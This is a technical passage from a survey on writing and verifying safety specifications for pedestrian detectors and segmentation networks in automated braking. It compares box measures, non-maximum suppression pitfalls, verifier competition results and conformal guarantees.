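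Cheng and colleagues took the largest ratio in the training data, then asked what else must be true for the enlarged boxes to cover every pedestrian on the road. They wrote the argument as logical formulas and checked it with a proof assistant, a program that accepts a conclusion only if it follows from the stated assumptions. The proof failed until they added the assumption that each label contains the whole pedestrian. The proof also relies on any behaviour seen throughout the training data continuing in operation, an assumption they call extremely strong. Methods that calibrate the enlargement statistically replace this assumption with a weaker one and a stated error rate.

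The theorem avoids that assumption, but it needs a guaranteed IoU for every image. The verification methods for IoU can supply one for a specified set of inputs. But if the verifier already has a range for each edge, converting those ranges to an IoU discards most of the information. With 3 pixels of uncertainty on each edge, the example pedestrian's worst-case IoU is 0.58, and the theorem then requires a factor of 2.45, which adds about 40 pixels above and below a box of the correct height. Adding 3 pixels to each side would guarantee the same coverage.

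### Enclosure as four inequalities

Enclosure, the condition that the predicted box contains the whole true box, is simpler to verify than IoU. With $l$, $r$, $d$ and $u$ for the predicted left, right, lower and upper edges, and stars for the true ones, it reads

$$l \le l^*, \qquad r \ge r^*, \qquad d \le d^*, \qquad u \ge u^*.$$

For a fixed true box, the starred values are constants, so each condition is a linear inequality on one output, with no products or divisions to bound. The verifier can also check the four conditions separately, because all four hold for every image exactly when each one does so individually. For detectors that output a centre $c$ and a width $w$, the left edge is $c - w/2$, so the condition is still linear in $c$ and $w$. If the input set includes camera motion, the verifier has to bound the difference between each predicted edge and its target, which also moves.

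Strict enclosure poorly suits a detector trained to predict exact edges, because about half of its small errors will put an edge inside the true box. A detector with an average error of one pixel would fail on most images even without noise. An engineer can fix this by adding a constant margin to the outputs. Moving every edge outwards by 4 pixels and then requiring enclosure is the same as requiring that no original edge lies more than 4 pixels inside the true box. The margin adds nothing non-linear to the network.

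Enclosure also needs an upper limit on size. A detector that always outputs the whole image encloses every pedestrian, and a verifier would prove it correct. The table compares four boxes for the pedestrian at 30 m. Its third column gives the intersection over ground truth (IoGT), the share of the true box that the predicted box covers:

$$\mathrm{IoGT}(P,G) = \frac{\text{area}(P \cap G)}{\text{area}(G)}.$$

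| Predicted box | IoU | IoGT | Encloses the pedestrian | Distance read from the lower edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1 | 1 | Yes | 30 m |
| Upper half only | 0.5 | 0.5 | No | 69 m |
| Twice as wide, lower edge 10 pixels too low | 0.425 | 1 | Yes | 25 m |
| The whole image, 1,920 by 1,080 pixels | 0.0005 | 1 | Yes | 2.8 m |

IoGT equals 1 exactly when the predicted box encloses the true one. A threshold below 1 limits the error of the lower edge just as the same IoU threshold does, so keeping that error within 7 pixels again requires a threshold of about 0.87. Unlike IoU, IoGT does not penalise oversized predictions.

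The size limit can also be linear, with one more inequality per edge. For the example scene, an engineer might let the lower edge lie up to 7 pixels too high, because of the stopping margin, and up to 10 pixels too low, which gives a distance estimate of 25 m. The sides might extend up to 8 pixels (about 25 cm) beyond the pedestrian before someone standing at the kerb seems to block the lane. The upper edge could have a very loose limit, since this planner does not use it. The published rule that a box may be at most 10% larger than the pedestrian is much stricter, as it allows only 1.7 extra pixels across the whole width at 30 m.

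This form follows the hazard analysis directly, and existing tools can already handle it. With IoU, one threshold works for objects of any size, which is convenient for ranking detectors on a benchmark but unnecessary in a specification for one set of scenes.

### Measures that use the car's position

An image box has no depth of its own. A detector that outputs boxes in three dimensions can place a large box far behind a pedestrian, and in the image that box still encloses them. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *USC*, therefore add a condition on distance. Their uncompromising spatial constraints (USC) have three parts:

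- **Enclosure in the image.** Project the corners of both three-dimensional boxes into the image and draw the smallest upright rectangle around each set. The predicted rectangle must contain the true one.
- **Nearest point.** Seen from above, with the car at the origin, the nearest point of the predicted box must be no farther away than the nearest point of the true box: $\|v_P^c\| \le \|v_G^c\|$.
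- **Facing sides.** The sides of the two boxes that face the car must not cross. Without this condition, a rotated box could have one corner close to the car and still leave part of the object exposed.

To grade boxes that fail, they multiply the IoGT of the rectangles by an average distance ratio,

$$\mathrm{ADR} = \left(\prod_{i \in \{c,\,l,\,r\}} \frac{\|v_G^i\|}{\max(\|v_P^i\|,\, \|v_G^i\|)}\right)^{1/3},$$

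taken over the nearest, leftmost and rightmost points as seen from the car. If the detector places the pedestrian at 35 m instead of 30 m, this ratio is about 0.86. That is a mild penalty for an error that uses up the whole stopping margin, so the graded score needs a carefully chosen threshold before it can serve as a safety requirement. The yes-or-no conditions are clearer, but a verifier has to handle the lengths and the rotation. For an unrotated box directly ahead, the nearest-point condition is again one linear inequality.

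Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *EC-IoU*, keep the form of IoU but give more weight to the parts of the object that are closer to the car. If $\rho$ is the distance from the car and $\rho_G$ that of the object's centre, a point in the true box has the weight $\omega = (\rho_G/\rho)^{\gamma}$, where a larger exponent $\gamma$ increases the preference for the near side. Ego-centric IoU is then

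$$\text{EC-IoU}(P,G) = \frac{A_\omega(P \cap G)}{A_\omega(G) + A(P) - A(P \cap G)},$$

where $A$ is the ordinary area and $A_\omega$ the weighted one. It lies between 0 and 1 and equals 1 only for a perfect match, so it does penalise oversized boxes.

For a car 4 m long whose centre is 10 m ahead, a box of the right size placed 1 m too close or 1 m too far has an IoU of 0.6. With $\gamma = 2$, the ego-centric IoU is 0.66 for the closer box and 0.54 for the farther one. But the weights become nearly equal as the object gets farther away or smaller. For a pedestrian 0.5 m deep at 30 m, the scores for boxes placed 12.5 cm too close and 12.5 cm too far differ by only 0.005. In the example scene, ego-centric IoU is practically the same as IoU. It is also harder to verify because the weighted area has no simple formula; Liao and colleagues approximate it from the weights at the corners.

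The measure closest to the braking requirement is the support distance error of Deng and colleagues. Draw one line through the car in its direction of travel and another through its centre at right angles to the first. The lateral support distance is the shortest distance from the object's boundary to the line of travel, and the longitudinal support distance is the shortest distance to the other line. For each of them,

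$$\mathrm{SDE} = \text{true distance} - \text{predicted distance}.$$

The error is positive when the predicted shape extends too far towards the car and negative when it leaves part of the object uncovered. In the example scene, the planner tolerates any longitudinal error above −5 m. For their overall score, Deng and colleagues take the larger of the two absolute values, which discards the sign. A specification should keep the sign, because placing a pedestrian 5 m too close has very different consequences from placing them 5 m too far away.

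Even ground-truth boxes have errors when compared with the object's shape, assembled from laser points over many frames. The average error is 6 cm for objects within 5 m and 13 cm for those 20 to 40 m away, partly because a rectangle does not follow the rounded corners of a car. A tolerance of a few centimetres on box edges would therefore be smaller than the error in the ground-truth boxes.

### Evidence from simulated collisions

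These measures are plausible on geometric grounds, but that does not show that detectors with better scores lead to fewer collisions. Liao and colleagues tested this with 12 camera-based detectors in a simulated valet-parking scene, where a pedestrian crosses in front of the car and an automatic braking function acts on the detections. They ran 100 simulations per detector and compared each detector's collision rate with its scores.

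Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, give the resulting correlations, ignoring their sign:

| Score | Correlation with collision rate |
|---|---|
| Mean average precision (mAP) | 0.699 |
| nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) | 0.806 |
| Average USC score | 0.814 |
| Average of NDS and the USC score (NDS-USC) | 0.925 |

NDS, from the public driving dataset nuScenes, combines mAP with errors in position, size, orientation, speed and other attributes. The USC score alone does barely better than NDS. It is calculated only from boxes matched to a real object, so missing a pedestrian completely does not lower it. NDS does count missed objects, which probably explains why combining the two scores works best.

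Twelve detectors is a small sample for this comparison. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.75 to 0.98 for NDS-USC and from 0.43 to 0.94 for NDS. A parking scene also tests only part of the problem. At 10 km/h, the example car stops within about 2 m after confirming a pedestrian, so errors on pedestrians 30 m away would hardly affect the result.

In another simulation study, the standard scores correlated strongly with collisions. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023) connected 16 lidar detectors to a single planner and drove 36 urban routes with each in the CARLA simulator. Average precision had a correlation of 0.903 with the number of collisions, and NDS had 0.907. Weighting objects by their closeness raised the correlation for average precision to 0.955. This supports giving nearby objects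 more weight, but gives little reason to think that ordinary average precision is a poor predictor of crashes. The correlations may be high partly because half of the 16 detectors were versions saved halfway through training, which widens the range of quality and makes a correlation easier to find.

Liao and colleagues (2026) scored nine detector configurations on nuScenes: four with cameras, four with lidar and one with both. The camera detectors came much closer to the others on the USC score than on IoU, because USC does not penalise boxes that are too large or too near. PGD and BEVFusion, which do well on the standard scores, looked weaker on USC. The choice of measure therefore changes which detector looks best, but the comparison involved no driving, so it cannot show which ranking is right.

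The same paper gives a clearer example of an error that IoU doesn't detect. At an intersection near Munich, adding roadside sensors to a car's own lidar raised the detector's mean average precision from 57.0% to 67.5% for objects visible from the car, with boxes matched by IoU. When Liao and colleagues matched boxes by ego-centric IoU instead, the score rose only from 55.1% to 55.8%. With the roadside data, the detector was better at finding objects but tended to place their boxes slightly too far from the car.

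They also added ego-centric IoU to the training objective of SparseDrive, a network that detects objects and plans a path from camera images. This reduced the collision rate from 0.111% to 0.078%, a drop of nearly 30%, averaged over ten training runs. The network planned safer paths even though its NDS, a standard detection score, fell slightly from 52.4% to 51.5%.

However, this collision rate is computed offline by comparing planned paths with recorded traffic, which cannot react to the car. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that standard offline scores correlate poorly with how well a system drives in simulation. Two of them, designed to predict driving success, had correlations of only 0.22 and 0.56 with an overall driving score. The 30% figure is a good reason to try the training method in a simulator with reacting traffic, but it is not enough to predict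 how many crashes the method would prevent.

Even a perfect correlation across detectors would not rule out the error in the example scene. A detector that covers 999 of 1,000 pedestrians completely and only the upper half of the other has an average IoGT of 0.9995. But if the half-covered pedestrian is the one at 30 m, the planner still receives a distance of 69 m.

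## Guaranteeing that an object is detected

The box conditions described so far assume that the detector outputs a box for the pedestrian. If every score falls below the threshold, the planner receives no box and there is no lower edge to check. A specification must therefore guarantee that a usable box exists. Because real detectors produce hundreds of candidate boxes, it must also define which ones count as detections of this pedestrian.

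Let $s_j(x)$ be the score of candidate $j$ in image $x$, and $\theta$ the threshold. Requiring only that some candidate reaches $\theta$ is too weak, because a box around a parked car would do. Adding the class "pedestrian" excludes the car, but not a second pedestrian on the pavement. Only the position ties the box to the person in the lane. The full property is

$$\forall x \in X\;\;\exists j:\quad s_j(x) \ge \theta \;\wedge\; c_j(x) \in C \;\wedge\; p_j(x) \ge 0.$$

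Here $c_j(x)$ is the predicted class and $C$ is the set of classes the planner can accept. For a pedestrian standing in the lane, the exact class hardly matters, so $C$ could also contain "cyclist". The position margin $p_j(x)$ is the smallest slack among the position inequalities, such as those for enclosure and size limits, and is negative if any of them fails. The lower-edge inequality alone would not be enough, because a box around a nearer car in the next lane also ends low enough in the image to satisfy it.

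All three conditions must hold for the same candidate box. If an engineer proves separately that some box has the right class and that some box has the right position, a detector can pass with a "pedestrian" box on the pavement and a "traffic light" box around the person in the lane.

### Missed, misclassified and spurious detections

Elboher and colleagues define three kinds of failure for a whole list of detections. Let $G_1,\dots,G_m$ be the true boxes, $D_1,\dots,D_n$ the boxes in the output, and $\tau$ the minimum IoU. An image contains

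- a missed object if $m > n$, or if some $G_i$ has an IoU below $\tau$ with every $D_j$;
- a misclassified object if $m > n$, or if for some $G_i$ every $D_j$ has either an IoU below $\tau$ or the wrong class;
- a spurious detection if $n > m$, or if for some $D_j$ every $G_i$ has either an IoU below $\tau$ or a different class.

Every missed object also counts as misclassified, so a proof that rules out misclassification covers both.

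The counting conditions correctly prevent a single box from counting as a detection of two pedestrians. Suppose two pedestrians at 30 m overlap in the image, one of them 8 pixels to the right of the other. A single box around both is 25 pixels wide, and its IoU with each pedestrian's own 17-pixel box is $17/25 = 0.68$. At $\tau = 0.5$ this box matches both people, but the image still counts as a miss because $m = 2$ and $n = 1$.

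But the condition compares only totals. If the detector also reports a phantom pedestrian on a lamp post, then $m = n = 2$ and the definition no longer identifies a miss. Ruling out spurious detections as well solves the problem for two pedestrians, but not for three. One box could cover pedestrians 1 and 2 while two boxes both cover pedestrian 3. The totals would agree, every pedestrian would have a box and every box would have a pedestrian, yet the planner would receive only two distinct obstacles.

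Closing the gap for any number of objects takes a one-to-one matching $\pi$, which assigns each true object its own box:

$$\forall x \in X\;\;\exists\, \pi \text{ one-to-one}:\quad \mathrm{IoU}(G_i, D_{\pi(i)}) > \tau \;\wedge\; c(G_i) = c(D_{\pi(i)}) \quad\text{for every } i.$$

Braking rarely requires matching each pedestrian to a separate box, since the car stops for a merged box just as it does for two separate ones. The matching matters when the pedestrians separate and one walks towards the lane while the tracker follows a single object.

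Elboher and colleagues tested only a special case of the general definitions, with one object and one output box, and left post-processing to future work. In this case the number of boxes always equals the number of objects, and a box is spurious exactly when the object is missed. Because these networks always output a box, a "missed" object in their results is one whose box is misplaced.

With a single box, they can also check the IoU and the class in separate runs of the verifier. Their program searches for counterexamples to both conditions, then tries quick proofs, and finally alternates between the two with a time limit that doubles each round. Checking the conditions separately is sound only because both concern the same box.

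### One named candidate or any candidate

Aubard, Antal and colleagues (2024), in *ROSAR*, use a simpler property for an underwater vehicle that looks for harbour walls in sonar images. They pick one candidate $b$ that the detector reports in the clean image $\bar{x}$. Each pixel may then change by a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its own value:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\bar{x} \le x \le (1+\varepsilon)\,\bar{x} \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; s_b(x) \ge \theta \;\wedge\; \text{the class of } b \text{ stays the same.}$$

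The condition on the output is a short list of linear inequalities, a form that suits verifiers well. It does not constrain position, so box $b$ may move off the wall as long as its score and class still satisfy the inequalities. The specification is based on the detector's output for the clean image, so a wall that the detector misses there gets no specification.

Naming the candidate also makes the property stricter than the planner needs. Suppose a pedestrian stands near the border between two grid cells, and a disturbance $t$ between 0 and 1 shifts the image so that responsibility passes from one candidate to the other, with scores

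$$s_1 = 0.9 - 0.6\,t, \qquad s_2 = 0.3 + 0.6\,t.$$

Each score drops to 0.3 somewhere in the range, so neither candidate stays at or above 0.5 throughout. But the higher score is always at least 0.6, so the detector always reports the pedestrian. A verifier can prove this by splitting the range at $t = 0.5$ and using a different candidate on each side. It can also prove it from the sum $s_1 + s_2 = 1.2$, since two scores below 0.5 would add up to less than 1. The named version requires one $j$ that works for every $x$, while the existence version lets $j$ depend on $x$.

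Aubard and colleagues did not prove their property, because they judged a complete check infeasible on their computers. Instead, they counted the property as satisfied if α,β-CROWN's built-in attack found no counterexample within two minutes. They then used a five-step search to narrow down the noise level at which each box fails. This level averaged 1.07% of a pixel's value for the original detector and 1.57% after they retrained it on the counterexamples. For a mid-grey pixel, these are changes of about 1.4 and 2 grey levels.

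The retrained detector looks better on this measure partly because the noise search covers only boxes that the detector reports, so walls it no longer finds cannot lower its noise tolerance. On the clean validation images, its false positives fell from 76 to 15, but its share of true positives also fell, from 82% to 54%.

The second disturbance tested was dark horizontal lines, which appear when a storm lifts the sonar out of the water. These lines are black in the recordings, but the attack caused failures when it could dim the chosen rows by only about 7% on average, or 10% after retraining.

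### How the denial grows

A specification file describes the counterexample, so its author has to deny the property. For a condition on scores alone this is easy. The denial of "some candidate scores at least $\theta$" is

$$s_1(x) < \theta \;\wedge\; s_2(x) < \theta \;\wedge\; \dots \;\wedge\; s_{845}(x) < \theta$$

for the $13 \times 13 \times 5 = 845$ candidates of the competition's YOLO network. It is long, but it is a single conjunction, and a verifier can treat it as one region of the output space.

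Class and position change this completely. A candidate now fails if its score is too low, or its class is wrong, or its position is wrong. The denial becomes

$$\bigwedge_{j=1}^{845} \big(\, s_j(x) < \theta \;\vee\; c_j(x) \notin C \;\vee\; p_j(x) < 0 \,\big).$$

The competition's rules describe a specification as a disjunction of conjunctions, which is a list of cases. Writing the denial this way means choosing one of three reasons for each of the 845 candidates, which gives $3^{845}$ cases, a number with 404 digits. The full count is higher still, because any other class can outscore the correct one and any edge of a box can be wrong.

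One remedy is to consider fewer candidates. The author can leave out any candidate whose box can never reach the pedestrian, because it does not help the proof. If one of the remaining candidates always qualifies, so does one of the 845. Keeping only the five candidates of a single cell reduces the number of cases to $3^5 = 243$. Including the eight neighbouring cells raises it to $3^{45}$, or about $3 \times 10^{21}$, so this remedy alone works only when the pedestrian stays well inside one cell. However, a counterexample found with fewer candidates may be harmless, because an omitted candidate could still report the pedestrian.

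A better remedy is to move the logic into the network, as with the IoU condition. Extra layers compute

$$M(x) = \max_{j}\; \min\big(\, s_j(x)-\theta,\;\; k_j(x),\;\; p_j(x) \,\big),$$

where $k_j(x)$ is the lead of the best acceptable class over the best unacceptable one. The specification then requires only $M(x) > 0$. Given the three margins, the minima and maxima take about 2,500 additional ReLUs. The cases have not disappeared, since each ReLU with an uncertain sign can force the verifier to split. But the verifier examines only the splits it needs, and for most candidates the bounds rule out a match immediately.

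Ladner and colleagues report that version 1.0 of the file format could not express linear arithmetic constraints, so even a condition such as $c - w/2 \le l^*$ on the left edge of a box required an extra layer. Version 2.0 can express this condition directly.

### Boxes that post-processing deletes

Even if a verifier proves that some raw candidate always detects the pedestrian, post-processing may remove that candidate before it reaches the planner. The documentation for HexDocs' *YOLO.NMS* gives typical settings. The program handles each class separately, discards boxes with a class probability below 0.5, and then uses NMS to delete any box whose IoU with a kept, higher-scoring box is at least 0.5.

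A proof about a candidate's confidence score may not guarantee detection if the detector compares a different score with the threshold. YOLO detectors often multiply the confidence score by the class probability before applying the threshold. A candidate with a verified confidence of 0.6 and a class probability of 0.7 then has a score of 0.42, and the detector discards it if the threshold is higher.

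NMS can delete a good box and keep a worse one. Suppose candidate $a$ exactly fits the pedestrian at 30 m and has a score of 0.6, while candidate $b$ covers only the upper 60% of the pedestrian and has a score of 0.9. Their IoU is 0.6, so NMS keeps $b$ and deletes $a$. The lower edge of $b$ is 23 pixels too high, so the planner estimates a distance of about 55 m. The car then brakes too late, even though the raw property holds in this image.

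NMS can also delete a correct box for a different object. Two pedestrians at 30 m, each 17 pixels wide and offset by $q$ pixels, have boxes with an IoU of $(17-q)/(17+q)$. This is at least 0.5 when $q$ is at most 5.7 pixels, or 17 cm on the road. NMS then deletes one of the two boxes even if the detector is perfect, so no network can satisfy the one-to-one property on these images with this NMS step. The specification has to exclude such images or merge the two pedestrians into one object.

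An engineer can carry a raw proof through NMS without modelling all of its branches. NMS deletes a box $a$ only after keeping a box $b$ that scores at least as high and overlaps $a$ by at least the limit $\nu$. If $a$ always passes the score threshold, the final list therefore contains either $a$ or such a $b$. It is enough to prove that $a$ is adequate and that every possible replacement is adequate too:

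$$\forall x \in X\;\;\forall b \neq a:\quad s_b(x) < s_a(x) \;\vee\; \mathrm{IoU}(a(x), b(x)) < \nu \;\vee\; b \text{ is adequate in } x.$$

This statement covers every $b$, so it splits into 844 questions that can be checked separately, and the cases don't multiply. Most are trivial, since a candidate at the other end of the image can never overlap $a$. The hard ones involve candidates close to $a$, because both boxes move with the disturbance and the verifier has to bound their overlap. If no single $a$ works for the whole input set, the engineer can split the set and use a different $a$ in each part.

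Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline*, verify NMS itself, but within output ranges that they estimate from sampled disturbances. They then refine the result to tighten the bounds. Their method handles practical YOLO models with the complete post-processing, which deterministic verifiers cannot yet do. However, the guarantee is probabilistic and applies to a chosen distribution of disturbances, so a rare disturbance that makes the detector miss the pedestrian may still exist.

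Another option is to change the detector. Ultralytics, the company behind recent YOLO versions, made NMS optional in YOLO26 to simplify deployment. Removing NMS also brings the raw output closer to what the planner receives. The score threshold remains, so the specification still has to include it.

### Limiting spurious boxes

A detector that assigns every candidate a score of 1 and the class "pedestrian" would keep a car from ever driving, yet it passes any property that concerns only scores and classes. Adding a condition on position may not rule out this detector, because 845 boxes of several sizes spread over a small image will often include one that fits.

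The specification therefore needs a limit on false alarms. Elboher and colleagues' definition of a spurious detection forbids any surplus box, including a harmless duplicate around a real pedestrian. For braking it is enough to forbid unmatched boxes where they would cause the car to brake. With $Z$ as the part of the image that corresponds to the planned path within stopping distance, the condition is

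$$\forall x \in X\;\;\forall j:\quad s_j(x) < \theta \;\vee\; \text{box } j \text{ lies outside } Z \;\vee\; \text{box } j \text{ matches a true object}.$$

Several boxes may match the same object here. An engineer who can accept a few false alarms may instead allow up to $r$ unmatched boxes per image, or allow unmatched boxes that last fewer than three frames, since the planner in the example scene ignores those. Both relaxations make the proof harder because it has to consider several candidates or several frames together.

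This condition is logically much easier to check than detection. A single candidate violates it by scoring too high, reaching into $Z$ and matching no object, so the verifier can check each of the 845 candidates separately and stop at the first violation. NMS only removes boxes, so if the raw output contains no spurious box that reaches into $Z$, the final list contains none either.

The ground truth is difficult to obtain because it must include every object in $Z$. A detector that reports an unlabeled pedestrian violates the specification. A simulator or a test track known to be empty avoids this problem.

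### What verifiers have settled

The table gives results for α,β-CROWN from Elboher and colleagues and from the 2025 verification competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) summarises the competition.

| Network | Parameters | Verified | Falsified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One digit, 90 × 90 pixels | 2.0 million | 183 | 240 | 257 |
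| One runway, 224 × 224 pixels | 16.9 million | 135 | 259 | 286 |
| YOLO benchmark, 52 × 52 pixels | unclear | 61 | 0 | 11 |
| CCTSDB-YOLO benchmark | 100,000 | 11 | 28 | 0 |
| Collins Aerospace benchmark | 1.8 million | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The verifier is limited to five minutes per question on the digit and runway networks. When it finds an answer, it usually does so quickly, averaging about 0.01 seconds for a proof and 0.005 seconds for a counterexample at the smallest and largest noise sizes. Elboher and colleagues excluded from these averages the questions that exceeded the limit, which were fewer than 12% of the total.

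For their traffic-sign detector, which also has 2.0 million parameters, a higher IoU threshold leads to fewer proofs and more counterexamples. With noise of 0.01, or about 2.5 grey levels, the verifier found counterexamples for 4 of 100 images at a threshold of 0.5 and for 58 at 0.7. The detector also gets the class wrong on 17% of clean images, so no verifier can prove the class condition for those.

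Only the YOLO benchmark tests whether at least one of many candidates reports the object. Four tools returned results on its 72 questions. NNV reported 71 as verified, α,β-CROWN 61, NeuralSAT 52 and PyRAT 40, and no tool found a counterexample. α,β-CROWN's 61 is a safer figure than NNV's 71, because NNV includes a method with only probabilistic guarantees alongside its sound ones, and Kaulen and colleagues do not state which it used here. On an image-classification benchmark in the same competition, NNV returned "verified" 190 times, and 19 of those results were wrong once the organisers allowed a rounding tolerance of 0.000001 when checking counterexamples.

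The conditions in these proofs differ greatly from those in the example scene. If a camera image 1,920 pixels wide were reduced to 52 pixels, the pedestrian at 30 m would be less than half a pixel wide. The benchmark's designers also trained their cut-down network on attacked images to make it more robust. The network's size is uncertain because the competition's overview lists 22,000 to 37 million parameters and 1 to 308 inputs, which cannot describe one network with 8,112 inputs. The description also omits the noise level, so it doesn't show how many grey levels the 61 proofs cover.

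The results were very different on the other two detector benchmarks, where PyRAT and α,β-CROWN agreed on every question. Both found counterexamples for 28 of the 39 questions in CCTSDB-YOLO and for all six in the Collins benchmark. CCTSDB-YOLO varies only two input dimensions, which probably explains why both tools could answer all its questions. The Collins network has 1.2 million inputs, and finding a counterexample on a network that large is much easier than proving that none exists. Kaulen and colleagues had no description of what these two benchmarks require, so the violations could be anything from a lost object to a small drop in a score.

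In 2025 the YOLO benchmark was in the extended track, which was for problems that fewer than half of the teams wanted to include. Ladner and colleagues list it in the regular track for 2026, again with 72 questions and an average time limit of 300 seconds per question. More teams now consider the existence property worth attempting, although the benchmark still uses the small network.

### A statistical guarantee for future images

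Conformal prediction does not need a verifier. It adjusts a detector's output using labelled images held out from training (the calibration set) and bounds the average error on new images of the same kind. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the confidence threshold, the box margins and the set of possible classes. The method treats NMS as part of the detector, so the guarantee applies to the final list of detections for a network of any size.

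The basic calculation is short. Let $L_i(\lambda)$ be the loss on calibration image $i$, between 0 and 1, where a larger $\lambda$ means a lower score threshold and hence more boxes. With $n$ calibration images and a target $\alpha$, the method chooses the smallest $\lambda$ for which

$$\frac{L_1(\lambda) + \dots + L_n(\lambda) + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

The added 1 accounts for the worst possible loss on the next image. One of the losses for the confidence step is 1 if the detector outputs fewer boxes than there are true objects, and 0 otherwise. With 999 calibration images and $\alpha = 0.01$, the detector may output too few boxes on at most nine of them. The expected loss on a new image is then at most 0.01, if the new image and the calibration images are independent draws from the same distribution.

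Andéol and colleagues enlarge each predicted box by a margin so that it covers the true box often enough, which is a statistical version of enclosure. The margins depend on which boxes survive the threshold, and choosing both from the same images would normally invalidate the guarantee, so they compute two thresholds. The detector uses the more cautious one, which keeps more boxes. They calibrate the margins with the other, which makes the margins slightly larger than necessary. If position errors and class errors are each limited to a rate of 1%, the rate of either occurring is at most 2%.

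The guarantee shares two weaknesses with the formal definitions above. The counting loss ignores where the boxes are, so a false box on a lamp post can again offset a missed pedestrian. In the localisation step, the user decides whether two people may share one box or each needs their own. The method also places no limit on spurious boxes, so a detector that outputs boxes everywhere has a counting loss of 0. Its losses must never rise when the detector outputs more boxes, which, as Andéol and colleagues explain, rules out a loss that keeps the number of boxes close to the true number.

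The guarantee limits only the average loss, so it does not ensure that the one pedestrian at 30 m is detected. If 1% of the images show dusk and the detector misses pedestrians in all of those but in no others, the average loss still meets the 1% target, even though every pedestrian at dusk is missed. Andéol and colleagues point out that a guarantee for each individual image is impossible without further assumptions. The average is also taken over possible calibration sets, so a detector calibrated on an unlucky set can have an error rate above $\alpha$.

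A formal proof covers every image in its set, including the worst one, but for existing detectors that set usually contains only slight variations of a single photograph. The conformal bound applies to all traffic that resembles the calibration data, but it does not hold if the car drives in snow and the data included none.

The braking requirement concerns several nearly identical frames, so an error rate per image does not give an error rate per approach. An engineer can instead treat a whole approach to a pedestrian as one item, with a loss of 1 if the planner gets its three consecutive detections too late. But bounding the failure rate at one in 10,000 approaches then requires at least 9,999 independent recorded approaches, and with exactly that many, the detector must not fail on any of them.

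## Keeping pixel classes stable in segmentation

A segmentation network has no candidate boxes, score threshold or non-maximum suppression, so a verifier can check almost exactly what the planner receives. Let $s_{i,k}(x)$ be the score of class $k$ at pixel $i$ in image $x$, and $c_i$ the reference class of that pixel. Pixel $i$ is stable over the input set $X$ if

$$\forall x \in X\;\;\forall k \neq c_i:\quad s_{i,c_i}(x) > s_{i,k}(x).$$

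Keeping a pixel's class stable is the usual robustness property of an image classifier, applied to one pixel instead of the whole image, so tools built for classifiers can check it without new theory. With 19 classes, each pixel needs 18 linear inequalities, and an image of 1,024 by 512 pixels needs 9.4 million. The negation of the full property is a list of 9.4 million cases with one inequality each. Each pixel adds only 18 cases to this list, whereas in detection the numbers of cases multiply.

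As with box edges, the verifier should bound the difference between two scores rather than each score separately, because a disturbance often moves both together.

The main obstacle to verification is network size. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) notes that the 2022 verification competition included only segmentation networks with fewer than a million parameters. VeriVITAL's *Semantic Segmentation*, part of the documentation for the NNV tool, warns that full street-scene models may be intractable even with NNV's faster, less precise bounds, and recommends probabilistic guarantees for them.

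### Three labels and three summaries

A verifier can give each pixel one of three labels. A pixel is stable if the inequalities are proved, unstable if some image in the set changes its class, and unknown if the verifier can establish neither. Tran, Pal and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness Verification of Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks*, turned such labels into summary measures and tested them on small pictures of handwritten digits. Pal, Lee and Johnson (2023), in *Benchmark*, give the formulas:

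$$\mathrm{RV} = \frac{N_{\text{stable}}}{N_{\text{pixels}}}, \qquad \mathrm{RS} = \frac{N_{\text{unstable}} + N_{\text{unknown}}}{N_{\text{disturbed}}}, \qquad R_{\mathrm{IoU}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{p=1}^{L} \mathrm{IoU}_p.$$

The robustness value RV is the share of stable pixels. The robustness sensitivity RS is the number of output pixels whose class can no longer be guaranteed, per disturbed input pixel. For robust IoU, the verifier compares the region of each of the $L$ classes in the reference with the region that keeps that class under the disturbance, then averages over the classes.

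The worked example is a 4-by-4 image in which three pixels show the digit 1 and thirteen show background. Darkening two pixels by one grey level changes the predicted class of two background pixels to the digit 7. RV is then 14/16 = 0.875 and RS is 2/2 = 1. Robust IoU is 0.615, the average of 11/13 for the background, 1 for the digit 1 and 0 for the digit 7. Leaving out the digit 7, which appears only by mistake, would raise the average to 0.92, so the result depends heavily on which classes the average includes.

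The example's specification file needs correcting before anyone reuses it. It asserts the correct class for each pixel instead of the negation, so a competition tool would report the undisturbed image as a violation. The limit on RS is also inconsistent: it is 100 in the text, which the example satisfies, but 0.8 in the file, which it does not.

Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, define the labels differently. They call a pixel non-robust only if every disturbance in the set changes its class. No pixel can meet that definition when the set contains the clean image. A pixel with a known counterexample then counts as unknown, so a low count of non-robust pixels in their results is not evidence of stability.

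### The summaries in the example scene

Suppose the network in the example scene receives a crop of 1,024 by 512 pixels at the camera's full resolution. If 99% of the pixels are stable, about 5,200 are not. The pedestrian's box covers about 950 pixels, so the network could relabel the whole pedestrian as road and still keep 99% of the pixels stable. Ruling this out requires the share of stable pixels to be above 99.82%. Even that is not enough for braking, because the planner calculates distance from the position of the feet. Losing the lowest 7 rows, about 120 pixels, uses up the 5 m margin, and ruling out that loss by the share alone would require about 99.98%.

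A drop in the share of stable pixels can also be harmless. Where trees meet the sky, a band 10 pixels high may switch between "vegetation" and "sky" across the full width of the image. The 10,240 unstable pixels reduce the stable share to 98%, which is lower than in the image with the lost pedestrian, but the car's driving doesn't change.

The other two measures don't solve this. If noise disturbs every pixel, 5,200 doubtful pixels give a sensitivity of 0.01, wherever they are in the image. Robust IoU gives small classes more weight, so losing the only pedestrian lowers an average over 19 classes by about 0.05. But if a second pedestrian stands 10 m away and covers 8,500 pixels, losing the one at 30 m lowers the average by only 0.005.

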